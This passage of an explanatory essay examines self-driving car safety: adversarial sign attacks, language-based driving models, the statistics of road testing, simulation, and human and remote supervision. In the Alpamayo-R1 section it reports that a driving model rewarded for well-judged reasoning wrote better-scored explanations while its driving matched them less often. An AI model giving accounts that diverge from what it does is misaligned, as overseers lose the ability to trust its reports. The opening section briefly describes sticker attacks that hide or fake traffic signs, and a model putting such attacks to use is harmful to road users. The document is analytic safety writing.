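Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory for signs explains part of the gap. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still registered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign. With ten such moments and an independent 90 percent chance of success at each, the attack succeeds overall only 35 percent of the time. Memory makes it easier to fake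 a sign, because the car has to detect the false sign only once.

The arithmetic is sound, but the test results do little to support the explanation. The one model without this memory resisted all six attacks tried on it, and the model on which two attacks worked had the memory. Differences between the public networks and the carmakers' software may matter more. The researchers also drove at only 5 mph, in sunshine on the roof of a car park, and tested driver-assistance features, not robotaxis. Their results suggest that a cheap sticker is unlikely to work on every car, but that some models are vulnerable.

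### Do these systems reason about what they can't see?

In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Mary Cummings (2021) attributes all this brittleness to machine learning's reliance on bottom-up reasoning alone, which builds a picture from sensory data. People also reason top-down, using knowledge and expectation to fill in what is missing. For example, a driver who sees a lane marking vanish under snow infers where it continues. Cummings argues that machine learning detects patterns but has no understanding of cause, so it has little basis for handling a new situation.

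She arranges driving tasks on a ladder of four levels, with more uncertainty at each step:

- Skill: keeping between two clear lane lines.
- Rules: stopping when a stop sign appears.
- Knowledge: working out that a red shape behind foliage is a stop sign.
- Expertise: deciding what to do when several signs contradict one another.

Learned systems do well on the first level, where most driving takes place, so demonstrations on sunny, well-marked roads look impressive. For the higher levels, engineers usually propose collecting more data, which Cummings compares to plugging leaks in a dyke with a finger. Each new sensor or condition requires more examples.

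One of her cases is a driverless shuttle that met a truck reversing slowly towards it. The truck driver expected the shuttle to back up, as a human driver would have. The shuttle had no rule for the situation and could not drive in reverse, so the two collided.

Her argument is too strong in places. A network that has trained on enough half-hidden signs can recognise another one, so the boundary between her second and third levels moves as datasets grow. Her crash examples also mix failures of reasoning with choices by designers. Even with better inference about what the truck driver wanted, the shuttle could not have reversed, and Tesla's engineers had not set out to detect crossing trucks.

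But she is right about how these systems handled uncertainty. A human driver who loses sight of a pedestrian and then feels a bump has reason enough to stay put, because the person may be under the car. Cruise's software settled on one explanation and acted on it. A system that reasoned under uncertainty would have kept several explanations open and given most weight to the one in which a mistake would do the most harm.

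Engineers can reply that a car does not rely on one network alone. Lidar measures the distance to an object even if the software can't identify it. A detailed map can include a stop sign that the camera system fails to recognize because of stickers. Fallback rules can slow the car when its sensors give conflicting readings. Abrecht and colleagues recommend combining sensors, partly because it helps against both adversarial patterns and object labels that change from one moment to the next.

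If two sensors each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same obstacle only once in a million. The car gets this benefit only if it brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle. If it waits for both to agree, it fails to brake for about two obstacles in 1,000, which is worse than relying on either sensor alone. Designers are tempted to require agreement because it prevents false alarms, and Tesla's reliance on camera confirmation before the Williston crash had this weakness. The misses also may not be independent, since heavy rain degrades both cameras and lidar.

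The reply therefore applies well to an isolated perception error, such as one misread sign, but less well to the crashes described so far. Uber's car had lidar, radar, cameras and a map, and its sensors detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact. In San Francisco, the car dragged the pedestrian while carrying out its fallback manoeuvre. Extra layers also do little when the car detects everything and still does the wrong thing, as when Waymo's robotaxis drove past stopped school buses.

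### Models that reason in language

Some developers now hope to supply the missing top-down reasoning with language models, which have learned a great deal of general knowledge from text and images. The versions built for driving, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images and text and produce a path for the car, sometimes with a written explanation.

The chip company Nvidia described one such model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). Its researchers prepared 700,000 video segments with short explanations that tied each driving decision to a visible cause, such as a vehicle that had reached a junction first. The model learned to write such an explanation before choosing a path. The researchers compared it with a similar model trained to produce only paths.

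| Measure | Paths only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the human driver's path, hard cases | 0.99 m | 0.87 m |
| Simulated runs in which the car left the road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Simulated runs with a close encounter | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| Distance driven between such events | 0.38 km ± 0.04 | 0.50 km ± 0.08 |

The first row shows the 12 percent improvement in planning accuracy that Nvidia emphasises. This measure compares the human's path with the best of six paths that the model proposed, which makes both versions look better than they are. The other rows come from only 75 simulated scenarios of 20 seconds each, in which other road users replayed recorded movements and did not react to the car. The cars left the road less often, but the difference in close encounters is well within the margin of error. Half a kilometre between events is far below what a driverless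 car needs, although the scenarios were deliberately difficult and the figure does not predict performance on ordinary streets.

*Alpamayo-R1* also shows that a driving model's written explanations can improve while matching its driving less often. After further training with a reward for good reasoning, as judged by another AI model, its reasoning score rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share of cases in which its driving matched its explanation fell from 62 to 53 percent. Adding a reward for consistency raised the match to 85 percent. Without such a reward, a model can learn to write a sensible account of one manoeuvre while carrying out another, and its explanations would then be poor evidence of how it will drive.

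In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a dataset and benchmark for rare situations from 20,000 clips of real driving. They included an unusual event only if it had made the car change its behaviour, for example by braking or yielding. People checked explanations of where things were, why the driver acted, and what might have happened otherwise. Training on all three kinds of explanation raised the planning score of the team's own model from 64.98 to 73.09 out of 100. A later Nvidia model, Alpamayo-1.5, scored 50.45, but unlike the other models, it had not been trained on this dataset.

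All of this gain came from training with explanations, not from generating them while driving. The model that scored 73.09 produced no written reasoning while planning. When Huang and colleagues trained a version that wrote out its reasoning first, it scored 70.23, against 70.91 for a comparable model that didn't. It also took 1.7 seconds per decision instead of 0.2. At 40 km/h, a car travels about 19 metres in 1.7 seconds, which is further than its braking distance. Nvidia reports a delay of only 0.1 seconds for its own model, so the delay depends on design and hardware, but the lack of improvement in the score is harder to attribute to them.

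The models' performance also still depends on where their training data came from. The team's best model scored 72.73 on another driving benchmark, NAVSIM, where the same type of model scored 81.95 after training on NAVSIM's own data. A model trained on NAVSIM did similarly badly on the first benchmark. Differences in cameras and scoring may explain part of the drop, but the score of a system that had learned to reason about traffic in general should drop less on new roads.

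A high planning score may not even show that a model uses what its camera records. The nuReasoning scores come from open-loop tests, in which the model proposes a path for a recorded scene but the path is never driven. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the camera image from a different driving model, and its average open-loop error rose by only 7.1 percent, from 31 to 33 centimetres. The model still received the car's speed and its movements over the previous three seconds, which in most traffic is enough to guess its movements over the next three.

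Losing the image mattered more in simulations where the model controlled the car. Its safety score fell by 14.6 percent, and in one scenario it drove on towards a stationary vehicle that it had slowed down for when it had the image. Even with the camera working, it collided in 76.6 percent of the simulated emergencies. He and colleagues tested only one fairly small model, so other models may make better use of images.

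## Why does road testing miss the rare failures?

Companies test self-driving cars on public roads to find dangerous failures so that engineers can fix them, and to prove that few remain. Finding the failures depends mainly on how many kinds there are, while proving that few remain depends on how often failures happen overall.

### Finding the failures

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary self-driving systems that differ in the same way as the two robotaxi companies in the earlier example, but he also specified the amount of testing. Each system drives a billion test miles and meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles on average, so each meets about 1,000 surprises.

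The first system is vulnerable to 100 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once every 100 million miles. Each kind comes up about ten times in the test, so with luck the engineers can fix all 100 vulnerabilities.

The second system is vulnerable to 100,000 kinds of dangerous surprise, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. The car meets only about 1 percent of them during the test, nearly all just once. Even if the engineers fix every kind they see, about 99,000 remain, and the average distance between surprises rises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million. To halve the original rate this way, the company would have to drive about 69 billion miles and would meet some 50,000 dangerous surprises.

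Both tests produce the same number of surprises, but a company can tell which system it has by how often the same kinds of surprise repeat. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed a statistical rule that uses the share of sightings belonging to kinds seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next sighting will be of a new kind. That share is close to zero for the first system and about 99 percent for the second. The estimate depends on how engineers sort surprises into kinds. If they file every odd encounter with a pedestrian under "pedestrian", many rare kinds will be counted as one common kind, and the estimate will be too low.

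Koopman invented his numbers, and his slides put a question mark beside the claim that the real world has a heavy tail. Older evidence from conventional software suggests that such tails exist. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data from several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They also give test records for a military-style command and control program, in which total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them removes less risk. People wrote those programs by hand, so the data is only indirect evidence about learned driving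 systems.

A large commercial fleet could eventually find rare failures that a test fleet can't. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and a fleet that covered 1 percent of that would reach 69 billion miles in a little over two years. But those failures would happen to paying passengers and other people on the road.

### Proving that few remain

Suppose a car has driven *n* miles without a failure, and its maker wants to show that its failure rate is below *r* per mile. If the true rate were exactly *r*, the chance of getting through one mile safely would be 1 − *r*, and the chance of getting through all *n* would be (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For small *r* this is very nearly exp(−*rn*). To claim a rate below *r* with confidence *C*, the maker needs this chance to be no greater than 1 − *C*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives

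*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *r*

To rule out a given failure rate with 95 percent confidence, a car has to drive without a failure for about three times the average distance between failures at that rate, because −ln(0.05) is about 3.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to US road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would need 12.5 years to cover it.

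A good car can also easily fail the test. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, which is what 95 percent confidence means here. A car twice as safe as human drivers would still fail about 78 percent of the time. One death would raise the total distance needed for the same claim to about 435 million miles, though it would not prove that the car is dangerous.

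The formula assumes that every mile carries the same independent risk and that test miles resemble the miles the car will drive later. Miles on dry suburban roads provide little evidence of how the car will handle snow. Most test cars also have a safety driver, who may prevent the crashes that the test is meant to count. Engineers must then estimate, usually by simulation, what would have happened without the driver's intervention.

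Poor records add to the problem. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that monitors a car's planned movements and decides whether to intervene. This software can brake needlessly or fail to brake when it should, but a coarse log may record both just as failures. They found that claims based on such logs can be dangerously optimistic, even when the analyst tries to make cautious assumptions about the missing detail.

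### Why a small improvement takes billions of miles

A maker will usually want to show that its car is safer than a human driver, which requires a reasonably precise estimate of the car's own failure rate. That precision depends on the number of failures observed. If failures are independent, a count of *x* typically varies by about √*x* through chance alone. The relative error of the estimated rate, at 95 percent confidence, is therefore about

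1.96 / √*x* ≈ 1.96 / √(*np*)

where *p* is the true failure rate per mile and *n* the number of miles. With 100 deaths the estimate is good to within about 20 percent, and halving that error takes 400 deaths. The safer the car, the further it has to drive to produce them.

Over 11.3 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths, and a car whose true death rate is 20 percent lower would cause about 99. The gap is 25 deaths, while chance alone typically moves the car's total by about 10. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a test at 95 percent confidence would detect the improvement 80 percent of the time over this distance. In a tenth of the distance, the expected gap would be 2.5 deaths and the typical chance variation about 3, so the improvement would be too small to distinguish from chance.

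Their results for three measures of safety are below.

| What the test should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human rate, if the car is truly 20 percent better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

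Showing that a car's death rate is 5 percent lower than human drivers' would take 215 billion miles of driving. A car with half the human death rate would need far less, about 1.1 billion miles by the same formula, although the approximation behind the formula becomes rough with so few deaths.

Kalra and Paddock also simplified in the car's favour by treating the human rate as known and fixed. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and many minor crashes go unreported. Their waiting times in years are out of date because they assume a hypothetical fleet of 100 cars, and Waymo alone now runs many more, but the distances they calculated still apply.

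### Each software change weakens the old evidence

All these calculations also assume that the car stays the same throughout the test, but companies keep updating the software, often to fix problems the testing found.

Strictly, the formula applies to a single version of the software, so the count of miles restarts at zero after every update. Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars cover about 5.5 million miles in three months. If the company released new software every three months, driving one version for that long without a death would rule out only death rates above about 55 per 100 million miles, 50 times the human rate.

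That reading is too strict for a corrected map label, but a fix can also introduce a new fault of any severity. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only way to become confident in a fix seems to be to run the software for a long time without seeing the fix cause a failure. Retraining makes the problem worse because it can alter a network's behaviour in situations that no one meant to change. Statisticians have developed ways to carry some evidence over from one version to the next, but these require an argument that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Finding failures and proving safety are therefore conflicting purposes of road testing, since each fix makes the earlier miles weaker evidence that the car is safe.

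### An older result about aircraft software

Safety engineers knew about these limits long before companies tried to sell self-driving cars. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, described the problem for flight-control software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A typical requirement was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, or one failure every 10 billion hours on average. At that rate, a single copy of the system would run for an average of about 1.1 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running at once would take about 114 years to produce one failure.

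Researchers considered whether they could shorten testing by using the trend in a program's failures. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell steadily as programmers removed the first six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation standard once they had removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

Human drivers set a lower standard, with 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At 25 mph, that is one death every 3.7 million hours, just short of what Butler and Finelli call "ultrareliability". A car that only has to match human drivers is therefore more than 2,000 times easier to validate than their flight software, so validating it takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving rather than the millions of years the software would need.

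Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in a different way. They considered an observer who has no prior opinion of a system and has seen it run for time *t₀* without failing. For this observer, the chance that the system runs for a further time *t* without failing is *t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*), so it has a 50:50 chance of lasting as long again. The same formula works for distance. If all an observer knows about a fleet is that it has driven 10 million miles without a death, the chance that it drives the next 100 million without one is 1 in 11.

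An assessor should know something about a car's safety before road testing begins. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) object that earlier calculations ignored all such knowledge, including evidence from the car's design. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, lets an assessor state a limited prior belief, for example 90 percent confidence that the car meets its safety target. It then calculates the lowest confidence in the car's safety that is consistent with that belief and the test results.

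This objection is fair, and a well-founded prior belief can greatly reduce the miles needed. But most of the evidence must then come from outside the road test. Littlewood and Strigini show that when a test lasts only a thousandth of the target time between failures, anyone who ends up believing that the system meets the target must have more or less believed it at the start. For conventional software, that belief can come from written requirements and a design that someone can inspect, but learned components offer much less of either.

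### Rarity also starves training

Dangerous events are so uncommon that most driving data contains almost no information about them. Liu and Feng (2024) call this the "curse of rarity" in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. It makes failures hard to find in testing and hard to remove through training.

Each training step averages over a batch of examples to estimate which change to the network would improve its results. If only one example in a million is a crash or near miss, about one in every 1,000 batches of 1,000 examples will contain one. The network learns nothing about avoiding crashes from the ordinary examples in the other batches, but those examples still change its values at random.

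Liu and Feng's 2022 preprint quantifies this noise. If a fraction *ρ* of the examples are safety-critical, the variance of the estimate is at least 1/*ρ* times what it would be if the calculation used only those examples. If *ρ* is one in a million, training would need at least a million times as much data to reach the same precision.

That figure is an extreme case because it rests on two strong assumptions. The first is that ordinary examples contribute nothing to safety on average, but ordinary driving does help a network learn to recognise pedestrians. The second is that ordinary examples produce as much noise as critical ones. Liu and Feng say this is most plausible early in training, when the network's values are still close to random. Later, the network makes only small errors on ordinary scenes, so those scenes should produce less noise. Still, the proof shows why collecting more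 of the same data can do so little for safety.

One remedy is to train mainly on the critical events, which someone first has to identify. A network needs to learn both from crashes and from near misses in which the car did the right thing. Even in a recording of a crash, only a few seconds may be relevant.

### Simulation

A simulator can run millions of miles overnight, repeat a dangerous scene with small variations, and hurt no one. It also helps with software updates, since engineers can rerun all the tests on every new version. Koopman objects that simulation "only tests things you have thought of", and he says the same of closed test tracks.

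Common hazards, such as roadworks, can also be missing from simulators. Most simulations use either recordings from a few cities or hand-designed scenes. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) converted dashcam videos of roadworks in 17 US cities into simulated scenes. It then tested planning software trained on ordinary traffic, and gave the software perfect information about the objects around the car. Three purely learned planners scored between 18 and 33 out of 100, a rule-based planner scored 53, and a hybrid of learned planning and safety rules scored 57.5. All of them struggled to change lanes where cones and barriers required it. These were research planners, not commercial ones.

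The work also shows how hard it is to make a simulation realistic. As a check, Ghosh and colleagues replayed the human driver's own route through each scene. The drivers had completed these routes without incident, so the replays should have scored highly, but only 2,201 of 4,244 scored above 90. Some of the other scenes may be accurate but were scored too low by the simulator.

### Making rare events common

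Simulated cars still need to drive enormous distances if dangerous events are as rare in the simulation as on the road. Importance sampling avoids this by making dangerous events more common in the simulation and then correcting the results for the change.

For example, suppose another driver cuts in dangerously close once in every 100,000 encounters, and the car crashes in 1 percent of those cases. The crash rate is then one in 10 million encounters, and a plain simulation needs a billion encounters to produce 100 crashes. If engineers instead make one simulated encounter in ten a dangerous cut-in, they get 100 crashes from 100,000 encounters. Dangerous cut-ins are now 10,000 times as common as in real life, so the engineers count each crash as one ten-thousandth of a crash. They get the same estimate of one in 10 million, with the same relative error of about 20 percent, from one ten-thousandth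 as many encounters.

Real traffic involves many vehicles moving at once, and the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of things that vary. Liu and Feng say that most such methods can therefore handle only short scenes with few other road users. In 2023, Feng, Liu and colleagues published a way around this in *Nature*. They trained the simulated vehicles around the test car to behave normally most of the time and to make a dangerous move when it would be most revealing. To make that training possible, they removed the uneventful moments from the data and joined the critical ones together. They then drove a real automated car on test tracks among simulated traffic and reported that their method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing.

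At that speed, 11 billion miles shrinks to between about 110,000 and 11 million. But the correction works only if the engineers know how often each dangerous move happens in real traffic. In the example above, if drivers cut in three times as often as the engineers assumed, the true crash rate is three times the estimate. And if the simulation leaves out some kind of event, such as a pedestrian whom the car has knocked down and lost track of, the estimated risk of that event is zero, however many more miles are simulated.

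An earlier method from Mcity, a vehicle-testing centre at the University of Michigan, had the same limit. According to Automotive IQ's *How much testing will prove automated cars are safe?*, it condensed about 300,000 to 100 million miles of driving into 1,000 test miles. But in its 2019 plan for a wider safety test, Mcity applied the accelerated method to the situations behind the most common crashes and proposed separate tests for corner cases. Accelerated testing is therefore good at measuring the risk from known hazards, but it does much less to find the other 99,000 kinds of surprise in Koopman's second system.

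### Counting lesser crashes

Another reply is to count something more common than deaths. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a mailing-list response to the RAND report, Bishop (2016) points out that 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each could show, with 95 percent confidence, that self-driving cars crash no more often than human drivers. That total of one million miles is roughly the crash figure in Kalra and Paddock's first row, and it also assumes a test without crashes. Bishop argues that the crash rate is a more important measure than the death rate because seat belts and airbags will still keep most crashes from being fatal.

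Crash rates show within months whether a car is clearly worse than a human driver, but they are weaker evidence about deaths. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death, but software may have a different ratio because it makes different mistakes. A fleet with half as many crashes would still kill more people than human drivers do if each crash were more than twice as likely to be fatal. The ratio also depends on who is hit, since seat belts and airbags don't protect pedestrians. The many rear-end collisions involving Uber's test cars before the crash in Tempe gave little warning that the software could lose track of a person crossing the road.

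Near misses can give more specific warnings. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) suggest in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that companies monitor unusual situations and respond to each near miss before a similar one causes a loss. That works best for edge cases that produce several harmless near misses first. In Koopman's second system, hardly any kind of surprise occurs twice during the test, so the first occurrence may cause a crash. A company can do better by treating each near miss as an example of a wider class and fixing the whole class.

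Koopman and colleagues add that many cars may meet the same edge case at once, for instance in a citywide power cut. Cars with the same software are then not independent tests, and a record of isolated near misses can greatly understate the danger of such an event.

Some surprises will escape every kind of test, so the car also needs to detect when it has met one and stay safe while it is uncertain, as Koopman argued in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018). Where the software can't do this, companies have relied on a person to notice the surprise.

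## Can a human supervisor catch what the system misses?

The usual remedy for brittle software is to put a person behind the wheel. People have common sense about situations they have never seen, and software doesn't get bored, so each should cover the other's weakness. This works only if the person notices an error and corrects it within seconds. The operator in Tempe was looking down. The job itself makes such lapses likely, so the operator's lapse shouldn't be dismissed as individual misconduct.

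### Why better software can make supervision worse

Suppose a test car averages 25 mph and makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles. Its safety driver has to step in about once in a 40-hour week. If the software becomes ten times as reliable, the car makes a mistake about once every ten working weeks, and a ten-second look at a phone has only about a 1 in 144,000 chance of coinciding with one. A driver can look away every day for months without any consequence and come to believe that it is safe not to watch, which is how automation complacency develops.

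Koopman argues that supervision gets worse during part of a system's development, as failures become rarer. Nobody would take a car that fails every few seconds onto a public road. If it fails every few minutes, the supervisor stays alert, and the main risks are fatigue and a clumsy response. The most dangerous stage comes later, when failures are still frequent enough to endanger the public but too rare to keep the supervisor alert. Inattention matters less only once the car on its own is nearly as safe as a human driver.

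The risk to the public depends on the software's failure rate multiplied by the share of failures the supervisor misses. The figures below are invented.

| Miles between dangerous failures | Working time between them | Share the supervisor misses | Miles between uncaught failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 week | 1% | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 weeks | 20% | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 20 years | 100% | 1,000,000 |

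Between the first row and the second, the software improves tenfold but the car becomes twice as dangerous. The two rows would be equally safe if the supervisor missed 10 percent of failures in the second, because failures would be ten times rarer but ten times more likely to be missed. This effect has a limit. Once the software fails less than once in 100,000 miles, the car is safer than in the first row even if the supervisor misses every failure.

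Companies are tempted to relax supervision as their software improves, but Koopman recommends tightening it during the middle stage. Uber cut the number of people in each car from two to one in the autumn before the Tempe crash.

Koopman's curves are hypothetical too, but laboratory evidence supports the mechanism behind them. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search cluttered displays for a tool, a simplified version of screening airport baggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16 percent when one display in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

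In those results, the number of missed tools fell from 3.5 to 0.3 per 100 displays, because the tools became 50 times rarer while misses became only about four times as likely. The results therefore don't show that rarer failures make a supervised system more dangerous overall. A safety driver's attention could well drop more steeply than the volunteers' did, because the volunteers had to respond to every display, whereas a driver can stop looking for minutes at a time. Whether a test programme gets more dangerous as its software improves depends on how its drivers behave, which a company can check with cameras in the cars.

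However, cameras measure where people look, and looking may not be enough. In 2018, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues published three test-track experiments in which 106 people supervised a car with highly reliable automation. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the automation did not respond. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) still hit the object while looking straight at it. The researchers concluded that these drivers had not understood they needed to act.

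Trained test operators would probably do better than these participants, but the result still weakens the case for relying on gaze monitoring alone, such as the chime that Uber added after Tempe. A supervisor has to keep expecting the software to fail, which gets harder with every uneventful hour. Supervisors also lose practice at the task they may have to take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants in 1983, and it now also applies to people who supervise AI agents.

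### From watching to answering questions

A driverless car has no human supervisor aboard, but it can request help from remote staff. They don't have to stay alert through hours of ordinary driving, which avoids much of the vigilance problem. However, the software has to detect when it needs help, and it often can't.

Koopman regards a robotaxi as a hybrid of computer and human driver, and he gives four conditions that the hybrid must meet to be safe:

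- The car recognises when it needs help.
- The remote assistant understands the scene.
- The assistant has enough time, and enough control over the car, to solve the problem.
- The assistant gives the right answer.

Even skilled staff can help only if the car requests it, and the assistant then joins in the middle of an event that the software is already having trouble with. A live picture may not show whether a pedestrian on the ground tripped or was hit by the car, or whether the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back. The assistant may have to review earlier footage, and Koopman expects that understanding a complicated scene can take tens of seconds or longer.

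Companies describe remote help as quicker and less critical. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its trucks stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo replied that its staff answer requests in "a matter of seconds" on average. It said the car keeps driving itself while it waits and, in the vast majority of cases, resolves the question before the answer arrives.

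An average of a few seconds is compatible with Koopman's estimate, since the requests include simple ones such as whether the cabin is clean. The difficult cases matter more for safety, and in some of them the car acts without waiting for a person. According to the same letter, Waymo's cars pull over after detecting a collision whether or not an agent has confirmed it. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over after a collision.

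Companies also give their staff different amounts of control. Waymo's agents can suggest a path but can't steer, except with a tool that moves a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph. Waymo had never used this tool outside training. Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, criticises the delay in the connection between cars and remote staff. The average one-way delay ranges from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, depending on the company. This is a serious concern for remote driving, but it matters much less when a stopped car is waiting for advice, because a person needs far longer than that to understand the scene. The report acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established how much delay makes advice dangerous.

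### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes what happened next.

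Three cars passed a school bus on its own side of the road. A Waymo then sent a remote assistance agent the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before the agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended, and the car behind the Waymo followed. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB had not yet determined the cause, and its report doesn't explain what the agent saw.

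The software did the right thing until a person intervened. It stopped the car, detected its own uncertainty and sent a sensible query. There was also enough time, since a stationary car could have waited. Of Koopman's conditions, the right answer was plainly missing, and perhaps also an accurate view of the scene. Human drivers nearby did no better, since they drove five of the six vehicles that passed the bus.

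All seven companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the office cites Austin as evidence against this. Cars can ignore some kinds of dangerous advice. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist rides into it, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist and the car can wait, as one of Waymo's did in a published video. But when a car requests help because its software can't tell whether the signals are active, it has little basis for rejecting the answer. In Koopman's example, the software can't tell whether a traffic light is red. If the agent gets the colour wrong, the car can't be expected to detect the mistake before it enters the junction.

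Markey's office also asked whether the agent held a US driver's licence, because about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. This agent was in Michigan, so overseas staffing does not explain the error. Waymo had already recalled its software in December over school buses. Asking a person caused the violation in this instance, although it looks like a reasonable safeguard while engineers improve the software.

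### When the whole fleet needs help

Even staff who never make mistakes can answer only a limited number of questions at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off its traffic lights. Six years earlier, Koopman and colleagues had used a citywide power cut as an example of a shared edge case.

Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, which is the correct rule, but the cars sometimes asked a human agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and that the checks had worked in smaller outages. That day its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Cars waited at junctions and in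 traffic lanes, adding to the congestion.

This can happen suddenly, as an invented example shows. If each request takes an agent 30 seconds, 70 agents can answer 140 a minute. At 100 requests a minute, hardly any car waits. If demand doubles to 200 a minute, the backlog grows by 60 requests every minute, and a car that joins the queue after ten minutes will wait more than four minutes.

At the height of the outage, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the affected area. One car could stop several times, so the number of stalled robotaxis may be lower than the 1,500-plus that some accounts report. In over 96 percent of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve a little over 60 cars, and Waymo's own crews or tow trucks handled nearly all of them.

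The delays affected people who had nothing to do with the cars. SFCTA (2026), San Francisco's county transportation authority, reports that stopped Waymos held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the outage. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a city dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. Stopping protects a car's passengers and the people immediately around it, but hundreds of cars stopped during an emergency can block roads that emergency crews need.

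More staff would not solve every version of this problem. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the outage also knocked out cellular networks. A car without a connection can't reach an agent, however many are on duty. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman says regulators should now demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. A California law gave companies until 1 July 2026 to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. That would shorten the wait, but firefighters have found that remote staff sometimes can't move the car.

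Waymo's main change was to send its cars information about regional outages so that they cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This should shorten the queue of requests for human help, but it also removes some of the human checks. If cars request help too readily, staff are overwhelmed when one event affects many cars at once, and if they request it too rarely, they act on mistaken readings that no one has checked. A threshold for requesting help that works on ordinary days can still be wrong for a disaster.

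### What companies disclose about staffing

Waymo has published more than its competitors. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one agent for about 43 vehicles, but many of those will be parked or charging at any moment. The fleet drives over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. At an average speed of 20 mph, about 1,200 cars would be moving at once, or about 17 for each agent. This is a rough average, because demand varies over the day.

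In its letter to Markey, Waymo treated its official operator-to-vehicle ratio as confidential, and its representatives declined to give the ratio at a city hearing in March 2026. They also would not tell the city how many staff Waymo had added to handle surges. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars receive help.

Waymo says its cars resolve most requests unaided, which is a fair objection to using the number of requests to measure autonomy. But the risk from bad advice depends on both the number of answers the cars act on and the share of those that are dangerously wrong. Waymo should have a good estimate of the error rate, because it tests its agents for correctness and suspends those who make mistakes until they retrain. Without both figures, outsiders can't tell whether the error in Austin was rare or a regular result of the method.

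### Advice or supervision?

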